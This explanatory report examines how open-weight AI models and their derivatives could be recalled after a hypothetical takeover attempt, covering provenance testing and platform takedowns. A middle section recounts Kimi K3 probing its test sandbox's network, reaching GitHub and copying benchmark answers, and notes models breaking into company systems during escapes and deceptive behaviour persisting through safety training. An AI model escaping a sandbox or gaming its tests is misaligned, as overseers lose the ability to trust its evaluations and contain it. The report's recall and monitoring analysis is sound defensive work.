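# Recalling open-weight AI models and their fine-tuned derivatives after a safety incident

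## What recalling a published model can and cannot mean

Recalling an open-weight AI model means trying to stop people from obtaining and using a model that its developer has already published for anyone to download. A recall would be needed if the model turned out to be dangerous. The most serious case is a takeover attempt, in which an AI system acts to gain control that people did not give it and could not easily take back. There is no known recall after a takeover attempt, so any account of one has to draw on smaller incidents, removals of individual files, and research on how published models spread.

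Recall matters more than it did a few years ago because downloadable models have become strong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

### Weights, derivatives and the people who hold them

A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model with freely available software. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, and open-weight if the developer posts the weights for download. "Open source" is a stricter label. Most developers who post weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does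 with its Llama models.

The model a developer publishes is the base model, and anything others make from it is a derivative. Fine-tuning continues the base model's training on new data, such as legal documents or text in a minority language. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when a program loads the two together. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one.

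Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, which can include an ability to evade monitoring. But further training also changes behaviour, sometimes for the worse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. So if a base model has a dangerous tendency, some of its derivatives may share it, some may have lost it, and a few may have a stronger form of it.

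Copies of all these files end up in different hands:

- Hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face, store model files and hand them to whoever asks.
- Inference providers run models on their own or rented machines and sell access, so their customers use a model without ever having its weights.
- Deployers use a model in a product or in their own work. Some hold the files and some go through an inference provider.
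- Private users keep a copy on a laptop or a spare drive, and nobody else need know about it.

No one has a list of all these holders. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several jurisdictions, and that researchers struggle to track them. Licences often allow this modification and redistribution. For example, Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model whose weights came out in November 2026, lets users modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. The licence's conditions deal with large commercial users, who must sign a separate agreement or display the model's name. Someone can pass the files to a stranger without breaking the licence or the developer learning of it.

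### The missing off switch

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Restoring the previous version was enough because every user had been sending requests to OpenAI's own copy. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. When they wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, though this doesn't show how many people have a copy, since one machine can download the same file many times. OpenAI could also publish a corrected version of gpt-oss-120b, but nobody with the old version would have to switch.

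An off switch built into a published model could probably be removed, because anyone who has the files can edit them. Weights are passive data, and using them does not notify a server. A switch would have to sit either in the software around the model or in the model's trained behaviour. Casper and colleagues call external safety tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights, and they conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. They had misuse filters and refusals in mind, but the same reasoning seems to apply to off switches.

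A developer can shut off a closed model only while its weights stay private. If someone stole the weights, the developer would be in much the same position as if it had published them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen model weights.

### Three aims behind one word

Recalling a car with bad brakes takes the brakes off the road, but sending back a model file leaves the sender's copy in place. With model weights, the word "recall" is used for three different aims, some much harder to achieve than others.

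**Stopping new downloads** is the easiest part of a recall. The developer can delete its own page, and a hosting platform can remove the files (a takedown). Either removal takes effect immediately on that site, but it doesn't affect copies on other sites, and anyone who has the files can upload them again under a new name.

**Stopping running copies** is partly achievable. An inference provider can remove a model from its own service, and a deployer can switch to another model. Each has to know that it is running the model or a derivative, and has to be willing or ordered to stop. On a private machine, the owner decides whether to stop.

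A recall generally cannot erase every stored copy of a published model. Holders may delete their files if asked, but no one can check that they did, and a single surviving copy can be copied again without limit.

Here, withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means withdrawal plus an effort to stop the use of copies already supplied. A recall can therefore partly succeed, and it can be worth attempting even though erasing every copy is not feasible.

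That distinction also clears up an apparent conflict in the *International AI Safety Report*. "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled," Bengio and colleagues write, explaining that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. This claim is about erasure and is hard to dispute. A few lines later they add that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove models, and that removal is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". This claim is about new downloads, and it is a good deal weaker. It covers only people without much skill or persistence, since a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues support it with a single reference and do not measure how large the barrier is. Casper and colleagues similarly hold that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but that nothing reliably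 prevents people from using and sharing existing copies.

Both works are mainly concerned here with people who want to misuse a model. In a takeover attempt, however, the most worrying copies in the first days would be those already running with access to the internet and other software. Most of the people running them would presumably be businesses and hobbyists with no wish to help a rogue system, so a warning might be enough to make them stop. A minority would keep their files whatever anyone asked. The phrase "casual malicious users" also leaves out the AI system itself, which might download its own weights if it can get access to a machine. A takedown would at least remove the most convenient source.

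Researchers have not closely studied how much recalling a published model would achieve. Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models, but they treat withdrawing and replacing hazardous models as a non-technical measure outside their scope.

### The Kimi K3 test of August 2026

The nearest real case is minor. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. It was due to release the weights on 27 July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026). On 6 August, the US cybersecurity firm Frontier Security announced that K3 had escaped from a test environment, as Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reported.

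Frontier had been testing K3 on defensive security exercises inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no contact with the internet. It had built the sandbox with Inspect, free software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the sandbox blocked incoming connections but allowed outgoing requests. The Chinese National Business Daily's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) adds that a list of permitted sites, there for software maintenance, included the code-sharing site GitHub. K3 ran commands to probe the network, which showed that it could reach GitHub but not most other sites. It then copied the benchmark's official repository, searched the files for the solutions and submitted them. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system reaches the measured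 goal in a way that the test's designers did not intend.

K3 harmed no third party. It attacked nothing after escaping, whereas models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into real companies' systems during similar escapes that summer, as The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes. K3 did not attempt a takeover either, since it gained control over nothing and used its access only to fetch answers. The entry in the OECD's monitor of AI events, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, classes the episode as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm followed, but software generated that classification, so it deserves little weight.

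Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was to blame. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, granted that the sandbox had a leak but took K3's use of it as a sign of missing internal guardrails. He told Bloomberg that this made K3 "a very good hacking model" (Insurance Journal, 2026). AISI replied that it had no part in the test and that the problem came from how Frontier had configured Inspect. Its spokesperson told WIRED that Frontier's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible" (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). Frontier answered that it had used Inspect's default settings (衡宇, 2026, *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*).

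An assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that Singer's remark about hacking is half right. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations, but in a simulated attack on a corporate network it reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5.

Apparently no one publicly tried to have the weights withdrawn. None of the press accounts above mentions a request from Frontier, AISI or any government, although a private request might not have been reported. In the policy argument around K3, Business Standard reports calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, stronger export controls on chips, and legal action against companies that train on a rival's outputs without permission. A coalition that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face opposed broad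 restrictions on open weights. None of these positions includes a procedure for a model that has already been released.

Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters or Bloomberg, and its staff told National Business Daily that the company would not comment. In October it announced K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material because it did not want to publish weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives the company's own figures of 81.0% on an internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. No outsider has verified these figures, and the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights went up on Hugging Face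 in early November. The new release does not alter copies of K3 that people downloaded in the summer.

The case is poor evidence on whether a recall would work, since nobody is on record as wanting one and little had happened to prompt one. It is more useful on timing, because Frontier published its finding ten days after the weights were due to be released and, according to Business Standard, the model was already in wide use by then.

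### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer publishes a base model in two sizes, a small one that runs on a laptop and a large one that takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs server hardware. The larger size is realistic, since K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Three months after release, investigators trace a takeover attempt to a system built on the developer's model.

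By that time, both sizes of the model are available on the developer's page and other sites. Inference providers sell access to the larger one. People have fine-tuned, quantized and merged both, and have posted many of the results under new names. Some deployers use a derivative without knowing which base model it came from.

Storage needs won't stop people from keeping copies of either model, because even the large one fits on a single drive that anyone can buy. Copying it takes about 33 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second and requires no special skill. Most running copies of the large model will be in data centres, whose operators can be contacted, but the small model may be running on any number of laptops that no one could list. A recall can therefore start with those operators if the system behind the attempt used the large model, but if it used the small one, most of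 the work will be persuading strangers to cooperate.

In the first hours after an incident, investigators may not know whether the system ran the published base model or a derivative of it, or whether a person had told it to do what it did. Unless someone acts before investigators find out, the files will remain available for download.

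## Deciding which models the recall covers

A responder, whether the developer's incident team or a government agency, needs a list of affected models before it can ask anyone to remove them or stop running them. The list includes the base model and its derivatives. In the hypothetical case above, people have posted derivatives of both sizes under different names. The quickest way to find most of these is to read what their uploaders declared about them.

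### What uploaders declare

An uploader on Hugging Face can tag a model with the name of its parent model and the method used to adapt it, such as fine-tuning. Software can read these tags for every public model and link each derivative to its parent. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* for the 2,556,240 models they retrieved on 3 February 2026. Where the tag was missing, they searched other fields, including the line in an adapter's configuration file that names its base model.

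They found usable links for 750,495 models, or 29% of the total. After they removed anomalous links, the network contained 685,139 models:

| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Base | 61,386 |
| Fine-tuned | 243,502 |
| Adapter | 270,177 |
| Quantized | 124,908 |
| Merged | 14,455 |

The five types add up to 714,428, about 29,000 more than the number of models in the network, presumably because some models fall under two types. Adapters are the largest group but the least urgent, since nobody can run one without a copy of the base model or something close to it. The fine-tuned, quantized and merged models are more urgent because each is a complete model that keeps working after the base model's page is removed.

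*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found family trees that reach nearly 40 generations, though most are much shallower. Its counts of fine-tuning links and chains imply that about 21% of fine-tuned models descend from another fine-tuned model, and about 6% have two or more fine-tuned ancestors. Even a shallow tree is easy to undercount. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives in the paper's snapshot, but only 18 came straight from the base model, so a responder who listed only direct children would miss the other 128.

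Many models also descend from the same few popular base models. The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' network holds 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the whole, and includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. None of these three descends from another, but merges and other models with several parents connect their families. A responder who followed links both up and down from an implicated Qwen model could end up listing GPT-2 as affected, so the search has to follow links only from parent to child.

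Downloads are concentrated in relatively few models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads in Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The popular copy of a model often isn't the developer's own. Among models created in the last year of that period, those from lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, drew 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's. A responder who sorts the list of models by downloads will therefore find repackagers near the top, and contacting a few dozen accounts may cover much of the downloading.

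### How much the declarations miss

The other 71% of models in the February 2026 data have no usable link to a parent model. Some are original models and some are probably abandoned experiments, but an unknown share are derivatives whose uploaders never named a parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an early attempt to reconstruct family trees, concluded that most models on public repositories lack the documentation needed for attribution. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) still describes "lineage mirages", in which sparse metadata hides a model's true history. For the most downloaded models, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record derivations by hand because the platform's metadata often misses them.

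Documentation fills few of these gaps. About two thirds of the models in the 2025 data had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. Licences are also a poor guide to a model's ancestry. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, often from a company's restrictive terms to a permissive licence. A model under the permissive Apache licence may therefore well descend from one with a different licence.

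None of these studies measures how often a declared parent is wrong rather than missing, but some declarations are certainly false. *FNF* (2026) reports that some developers copy existing weights, make superficial changes and claim to have trained an original model. A few use "weight repackaging", in which they add new layers or widen existing ones and then train the result a little more, so that the model no longer has the same shape as its parent.

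Different sizes of the same model cause a subtler problem because uploaders usually publish each size as a separate base model. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues do not count Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as one family. In the hypothetical case, the small and large models would appear as two unrelated trees. Whether the small one belongs in the recall depends on how the developer made it. If both sizes had the same training data and the same later training, they may share the dangerous tendency even though they share no weights. Only the developer can quickly confirm whether their training was the same.

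### Testing for undeclared derivatives

Before testing anything, a responder can rule out every model older than the base model, which is three months old in the hypothetical case. Hugging Face grew from about 1.88 million models in August 2025 to 2.56 million in early February 2026, or very roughly 350,000 every three months. If 71% of those declare no parent, about 250,000 candidates remain. Excluding image, audio and other models of the wrong kind might leave about 100,000.

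For these the responder needs a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. The best documented comes from Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. It needs no access to weights, and it relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's habits in place. It works like this:

1. The tester collects up to 3,000 short unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess. "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" is a good prompt. "To be or not to" is a bad one, because nearly every model would continue it in the same way.
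2. The tester gives each sentence to the suspect model and to the implicated base model, and records the first token (a word or piece of a word) that each produces. The similarity score is the share of sentences on which the two tokens match.
3. The tester repeats this with control models, which other developers trained independently, and scores how often each control agrees with the suspect.
4. For each control, a z-test estimates how likely a gap this large would be if the base model were really no closer to the suspect than the control is.
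5. The tester flags the suspect only if the base model beats every control by a margin too large to put down to chance.

The last step involves many comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest must fall below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

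Suppose the suspect matches the base model on 600 of 1,000 sentences. The test flags it if the closest control matches on 450, a gap of almost seven standard errors, but not if the closest control matches on 580, a gap of less than one. A fixed threshold could not replace the controls, because two models can agree often even when neither descends from the other. In Nikolić and colleagues' set of small models, independently trained pairs agreed on 33% of sentences on average, but two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%.

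The trial covered over 600 Hugging Face models in two sets. One contained 10 base models of 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 fine-tuned derivatives. The other contained 57 base models of under 1 billion weights, some as small as 30 million, and 383 derivatives. With 3,000 sentences per model, 90 to 95% of the models flagged were derivatives of the parent named, a figure known as precision. The test found 80 to 90% of the true derivatives. Statisticians call this second figure "recall", but it is called the detection rate here to avoid confusion with the recall of a model.

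Those figures depend heavily on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues cut the controls to four models picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the set of larger models and below 10% in the set of smaller ones. If the controls are all general chatbots, the normal similarity between two unrelated coding models will make them look like parent and child. The test will also clear a true descendant if one of the controls is itself an undeclared derivative of the implicated model, because that control will agree with the suspect nearly as often as the implicated model does.

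The tester only has to record the answers of the base model and the controls once, and can then reuse them for every suspect model. Nikolić and colleagues use almost exactly this situation, a problem discovered in a widely used base model, as their example. They also cut the number of sentences needed from 3,000 to 500, without losing accuracy, by choosing those on which the base and control models' answers differ most. Someone still has to download and run 100,000 suspect models, which is probably the larger job.

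### Larger models and people who hide

The largest model in that trial had about 3.8 billion weights because the researchers' graphics cards lacked the memory for larger ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, roughly 700 times as many. Later provenance studies have used slightly larger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, but these are still far below the size at which a takeover attempt seems most plausible.

The test may work better or worse at that scale. Large models have usually learned from much the same text, and their predictions may become more alike as they improve, which would shrink the gap that the test measures. Fewer independent models of that size are also available as controls. On the other hand, training a very large model costs so much that most people who adapt one will change it only slightly, which should make its descendants easier to recognise. In the trial, the detection rate with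 1,000 sentences was 86% for the set of larger models and 68% for the set of smaller ones. However, the set of larger models also had more reliable parentage records and consisted entirely of well-known general models, which weakens the comparison.

The trial also covers only people who were not trying to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the method could add noise to a model's answers, and they leave that problem unsolved. This hardly affects most of a recall, since an uploader who forgot to fill in a tag has no reason to evade the test, but it is a serious problem for the few who relabel the model to keep it available.

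A responder who has the suspect model's files can compare weights as well as answers, so simple tricks with the output won't work. But weight comparison can also miss related models. In tests reported in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two established methods gave noticeably lower similarity scores for some heavily fine-tuned models. After pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it, one method found almost no similarity and the other scored below 0.58 on a scale where 1 means a match. The paper's own method stayed close to 1 on every fine-tuned model. *SELF* (2025) reports recognising fine-tuned relatives of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, some of which older methods missed, and matching a merged model, EvoLLM-jp-7B, to the models it was made from. The inventors of each method ran these comparisons, so a responder would be wise to use two or three methods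 and look at where they disagree.

The original developer can help identify derivatives by using the order of its training data, which no outsider has. A language model remembers recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so its behaviour carries a faint trace of that order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's text correlates with the developer's training order. Because developers shuffle their data at random, an independent model's text should match that order only by chance, so the method can put a provable limit on false alarms. It works only if someone kept the training order and is willing to use it.

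### False alarms among 100,000 models

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 remaining candidates are undeclared derivatives of the implicated model. A test with a detection rate of 85% flags 850 of them and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 unrelated models, it adds 990 false alarms. The responder has a list of 1,840 models, and more than half of them are unrelated to the implicated model.

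Precision falls below 90 to 95% here, even though the test is no worse, because it depends on how common true derivatives are among the models tested. They made up 383 of the 531 models in Nikolić and colleagues' small-model set, but only one in a hundred here. The paper also reports a precision close to 100% when the tester already suspects a particular parent, as a responder would. That figure depends on the share of true derivatives too, and half the pairs in that experiment were true ones.

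The 1% is an assumption, because Nikolić and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate. Another team has since produced figures from which one can be worked out. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran the test on 176 models from 16 families as a preliminary to their own method. It detected 91.25% of 160 true pairs, and the reported precision of 99.32% implies one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs, or about 0.04%. One event is very little to go on. Even if the 2,400 pairs were fully independent, which they aren't, the true rate could plausibly be anything up to about 0.23%. With the detection rate held at 85%, the hypothetical list changes as follows:

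| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 850 | 990 | 46% |
| 0.23% (upper end of the plausible range) | 850 | about 230 | 79% |
| 0.04% (one in 2,400) | 850 | about 41 | 95% |

The bottom row is probably too hopeful for a real search. Li and colleagues tested popular models with declared parents, but the undeclared models will include odd and specialised ones for which the responder has no suitable controls. A newer, similar test gives a result close to the top row. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead of having models finish sentences. It selects questions on which the base model gives an unusual wrong answer, since unrelated models are unlikely to share it. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that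 allowed 1% false alarms.

Retesting the flagged models is the obvious way to reduce false alarms. If a second test had the same error rates as in the top row and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 990 false alarms to about 10 and keep about 720 of the 850 true derivatives. Two tests that compare answers may not be independent, because both may mistake the same model with similar training data for a derivative, so a comparison of weights is a better second step. Retesting would also increase the number of missed derivatives from 150 to about 280, and the missed models are likely to be the ones that people altered most.

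An organisation that wrongly receives a recall notice may withdraw a product or retrain a model unnecessarily, and it will take the next notice less seriously. This is a reason to confirm a flag before ordering anyone to act, but a weaker reason to hold back a request for information.

### Relatives that are not descendants

A positive result shows that two models are related, but most tests cannot show which came first. This matters if investigators trace the incident to a derivative rather than the original base model. Suppose the system behind the attempt ran a company's fine-tuned version of the base model. A suspect model that resembles this version may be its child, but it may equally be a sibling that someone else fine-tuned from the same base. If the company's training introduced the dangerous behaviour, the child is affected and the sibling probably isn't.

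Li and colleagues identify which of two models is the parent by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. The method treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Two children lie in different directions from the parent because their developers trained on different data. From one child, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction, because reaching either one involves undoing the first child's training. The method measures the angle between the other two models at each candidate and picks the candidate with the wider angle as the parent. In the simplest case, where the two updates are equally large and unrelated, the cosine of the angle is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at the child, a difference that is easy to detect. The rule fails if the children's updates are closely aligned, for example because two developers trained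 on nearly the same data.

On 176 language models, the method picked the right parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. Distinguishing parent–child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4% (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair). Both figures were measured against the parentage declared on Hugging Face, so errors there affect them. The method also assumes that someone has already identified the family and has every model's weights.

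### Merges and distilled models

A merged model has several parents, but most provenance tests identify only the closest one. If a merge is 70% a harmless model and 30% the implicated one, such a test could identify only the harmless parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead. In a trial with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

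Once a responder knows that a merged model has the implicated model among its ancestors, someone has to decide whether a 30% share of the weights is enough to include it in the recall. Lineage data doesn't show how much of a dangerous tendency survives at 30%, or at the 5% left after several rounds of merging. The simplest rule is to include every merge with the implicated model anywhere in its ancestry until somebody tests it. This is manageable for now because merged models are only about 2% of the recorded network. The workload could grow, since Laufer and colleagues suggest that nearly all models on the platform could end up in one connected group if merging becomes more popular.

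Distilled models are harder to classify. A distilled model learns from the outputs of a teacher model and need not receive any of its weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a suspect model as derived only if someone made it by further processing the base model's weights, and a model trained independently from scratch as unrelated. By that standard, a distilled model that started from scratch falls outside the recall even if it has learned the teacher's behavior. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, list distillation with fine-tuning and merging among the changes that can obscure a model's origin.

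Many distilled models start from another developer's weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on text generated by its R1 model. A recall of R1 that traced only weights would miss these models, because their weights come from Qwen and Llama. A responder would do better to list distilled models separately, using developers' announcements and model cards, and to test each one's behavior before deciding whether to recall it. Recalling them all automatically would go too far, because a model trained on another model's answers to mathematics problems, for example, may learn little besides mathematics.

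### How far the recall should reach

Even with a perfect family tree of the models, the responder still has to decide which ones to recall. The recall could cover every descendant, only those that still show the dangerous behaviour, or only those above some level of capability.

Covering every descendant is quick and easy to explain, since it needs only a list and no further tests. But it also includes thousands of models that could never have carried out the attempt, such as a small quantized model used to sort invoices. Their owners would bear most of the burden of the recall for little gain in safety. If many of them decide, perhaps correctly, that the notice isn't meant for them, they will be more likely to ignore the next one.

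A recall limited to models that still misbehave is fairer to those owners, but it needs a test for the behaviour, and takeover attempts are hard to test for reliably. The attempt may have depended on a particular task, set of tools or long chain of events that nobody can reproduce in the first week. A model that fails the test clearly belongs on the list, but one that passes may be harmless or may not have been tested under the conditions that triggered the attempt. Uploaders could also fine-tune a model until it passes, which might remove only the visible symptom.

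A responder has no sound basis for assuming that fine-tuning has made a derivative safe, because the evidence on whether unwanted behaviour survives fine-tuning is thin and mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively and found that the deception persisted through safety training. Because they planted the behaviour on purpose, the experiment shows that such behaviour can last but gives little evidence of how often an accidental tendency would. On the other hand, people have fine-tuned thousands of models to disable safeguards, which shows that further training can easily remove some behaviours. It is unclear whether a tendency to seek control is more like the planted deception or the safeguards. None of the lineage studies above tested for it, and Zhang and colleagues mention unsafe behaviour passing to downstream models only as a reason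 for tracing them.

A capability threshold is better supported, because related models do seem to have similar capabilities. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied 2,934 Hugging Face models and found that knowing a model's parents improved predictions of its benchmark scores. The correlation with the true scores was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than with methods that ignored descent. With as few as ten graded test questions per model, their predictions came close to those based on full evaluations. A responder could therefore estimate the capability of thousands of derivatives from their parents' scores and a handful of questions each, and reserve full testing for those near the threshold.

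The benchmarks in that study include science questions, mathematics and following instructions, and a high score is only a rough sign that a model could break into a server or copy itself. A threshold would also need a margin for error, since fine-tuning can raise a model's performance on one kind of task, and the software around a model can make it more capable than its score suggests. Still, this is the only one of the three criteria that separates the laptop-sized model from the large one in the hypothetical case, and it does so on the first day.

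The three criteria work better in sequence than as alternatives. In the first days, the responder could list every known descendant of the implicated model, put those above the capability threshold first, and ask holders of the rest only to report what they run. As investigators learn more, they could remove whole branches from the list, such as the base model and its other descendants if the behaviour came from one company's fine-tuning. The responder should be willing to add models because of behavioural test results well before relying on those tests to remove models. A derivative that passes can stay on the list until investigators understand what set off the original attempt, even though this will keep some harmless models there longer than necessary.

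## Removing the files from hosting platforms

After listing the affected models, a responder's next step is to get hosting platforms to stop distributing them. The developer controls only its own page, and every derivative is on someone else's, so removing derivatives depends on the platform. Hugging Face matters most because it is the largest general-purpose platform for model files, and most evidence about past removals comes from it.

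### What a platform can do

Platforms have several options short of deletion. When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the owner to make it private, gating it, or disabling access to it. Its content policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, also allows it to suspend or close the uploader's account.

Showing a model less prominently would achieve almost nothing in a recall, because software fetches models by their exact names. Gating is more useful. It requires users to accept the licence terms and provide contact details before they can download the files, as Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Investigators could still get the model, and the requests would show who else wanted it after the incident. But the contact details go to the page's owner, who for a derivative may be a stranger with no interest in passing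 them on. Gating also doesn't identify people who downloaded the files earlier.

Disabling access stops all downloads from the page, and the platform can reverse it. When Hugging Face took down a hosted demo over material in its gallery, *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff notice by no-mad, told the owner that they could probably still open and edit the page in the meantime. If disabled model pages work the same way, the page's history survives for investigators, including the declared parent model and the date of each upload. Deletion would prevent no more downloads, and it would destroy that record unless the platform kept a copy. A responder who has to choose in the first hours should therefore ask the platform to take the files offline but keep the page.

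A platform can also refuse new uploads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites a report by Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material. The hard part of such screening is recognising the unwanted files.

### Rules and requests

Hugging Face wrote its rules for harmful uploads, and they fit a takeover attempt poorly. The closest rule, which ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces, covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and allows immediate action. But the developer in the hypothetical case designed a general-purpose model, and nobody intended it to seize control of anything. Gorwa and Veale distinguish a model's intended use from its potential and actual uses. They argue that platforms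 can judge intended use most easily, because judging the others requires foresight or monitoring of real-world use. A takeover attempt is an actual use, so the platform would have to rely on evidence gathered by others.

Hugging Face's existing rules let it remove an implicated model on the day it learns of the incident. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that lets the company act on other kinds of content as machine learning advances, and ConductAtlas reports that the company's terms of service let it remove content at its own discretion. Neither clause requires the company to remove a model. ConductAtlas also notes that an uploader who objects can complain to the company and then take the dispute to an independent body under the EU's Digital Services Act.

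Who asks for the removal affects how it proceeds:

- **Any user** can report a model page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, so a responder who wants to avoid alerting people before the files are offline should email the company's safety team instead.
- **Rights holders** can send a copyright notice. The uploader can contest it, and the claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. If the claimant does nothing, ConductAtlas explains, the files may go back up.
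- **Governments** can write too. One file from October 2023 in Hugging Face's *takedown-notices*, a public collection of the requests it has received, carries the label "request from diu.mil", a US military web domain. Gorwa and Veale counted ten published requests from governments and companies by November 2023.

Copyright is a weak tool for a recall, because most open-weight licences permit people to upload derivatives. A licence clause that ends the right to redistribute once the developer declares a recall might get round this. Some licences already end if the user does certain prohibited things, and Hugging Face's policy covers content that breaks an applicable licence, so the platform would have a clear rule to enforce. The clause would have to be in the licence before release, and it would not stop people who ignore licences.

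Some platforms may not block files worldwide at a government's request. GitHub, which hosts code and some models, checks that a request comes from an official agency and that it identifies the content and the law that makes it illegal. It then blocks the content as narrowly as it can, often only in the country concerned. After a block in one country, anyone connecting through another could still download the model weights.

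### GPT-4chan and the singing Xi Jinping

Hugging Face has removed individual models quickly, and in one case before it had a rule that covered the model. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He had also run it on the board, where it posted more than 30,000 times. Gorwa and Veale recount that three days after the model appeared on Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demo and one-click deployment. Hugging Face staff eventually blocked access completely. The company published a content policy that August but did not add a clear list of banned model types until June 2023.

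In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that generated audio of Xi Jinping singing, but left up models that did the same for Joe Biden. One of its co-founders said that making models for political purposes broke the terms of the software they were built on, and that Hugging Face also forbids impersonation without consent, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Gorwa and Veale could not tell who had asked for one of the removals, because Hugging Face had blacked out part of the request. A later note on the file attributes the request to the author of the voice-conversion software.

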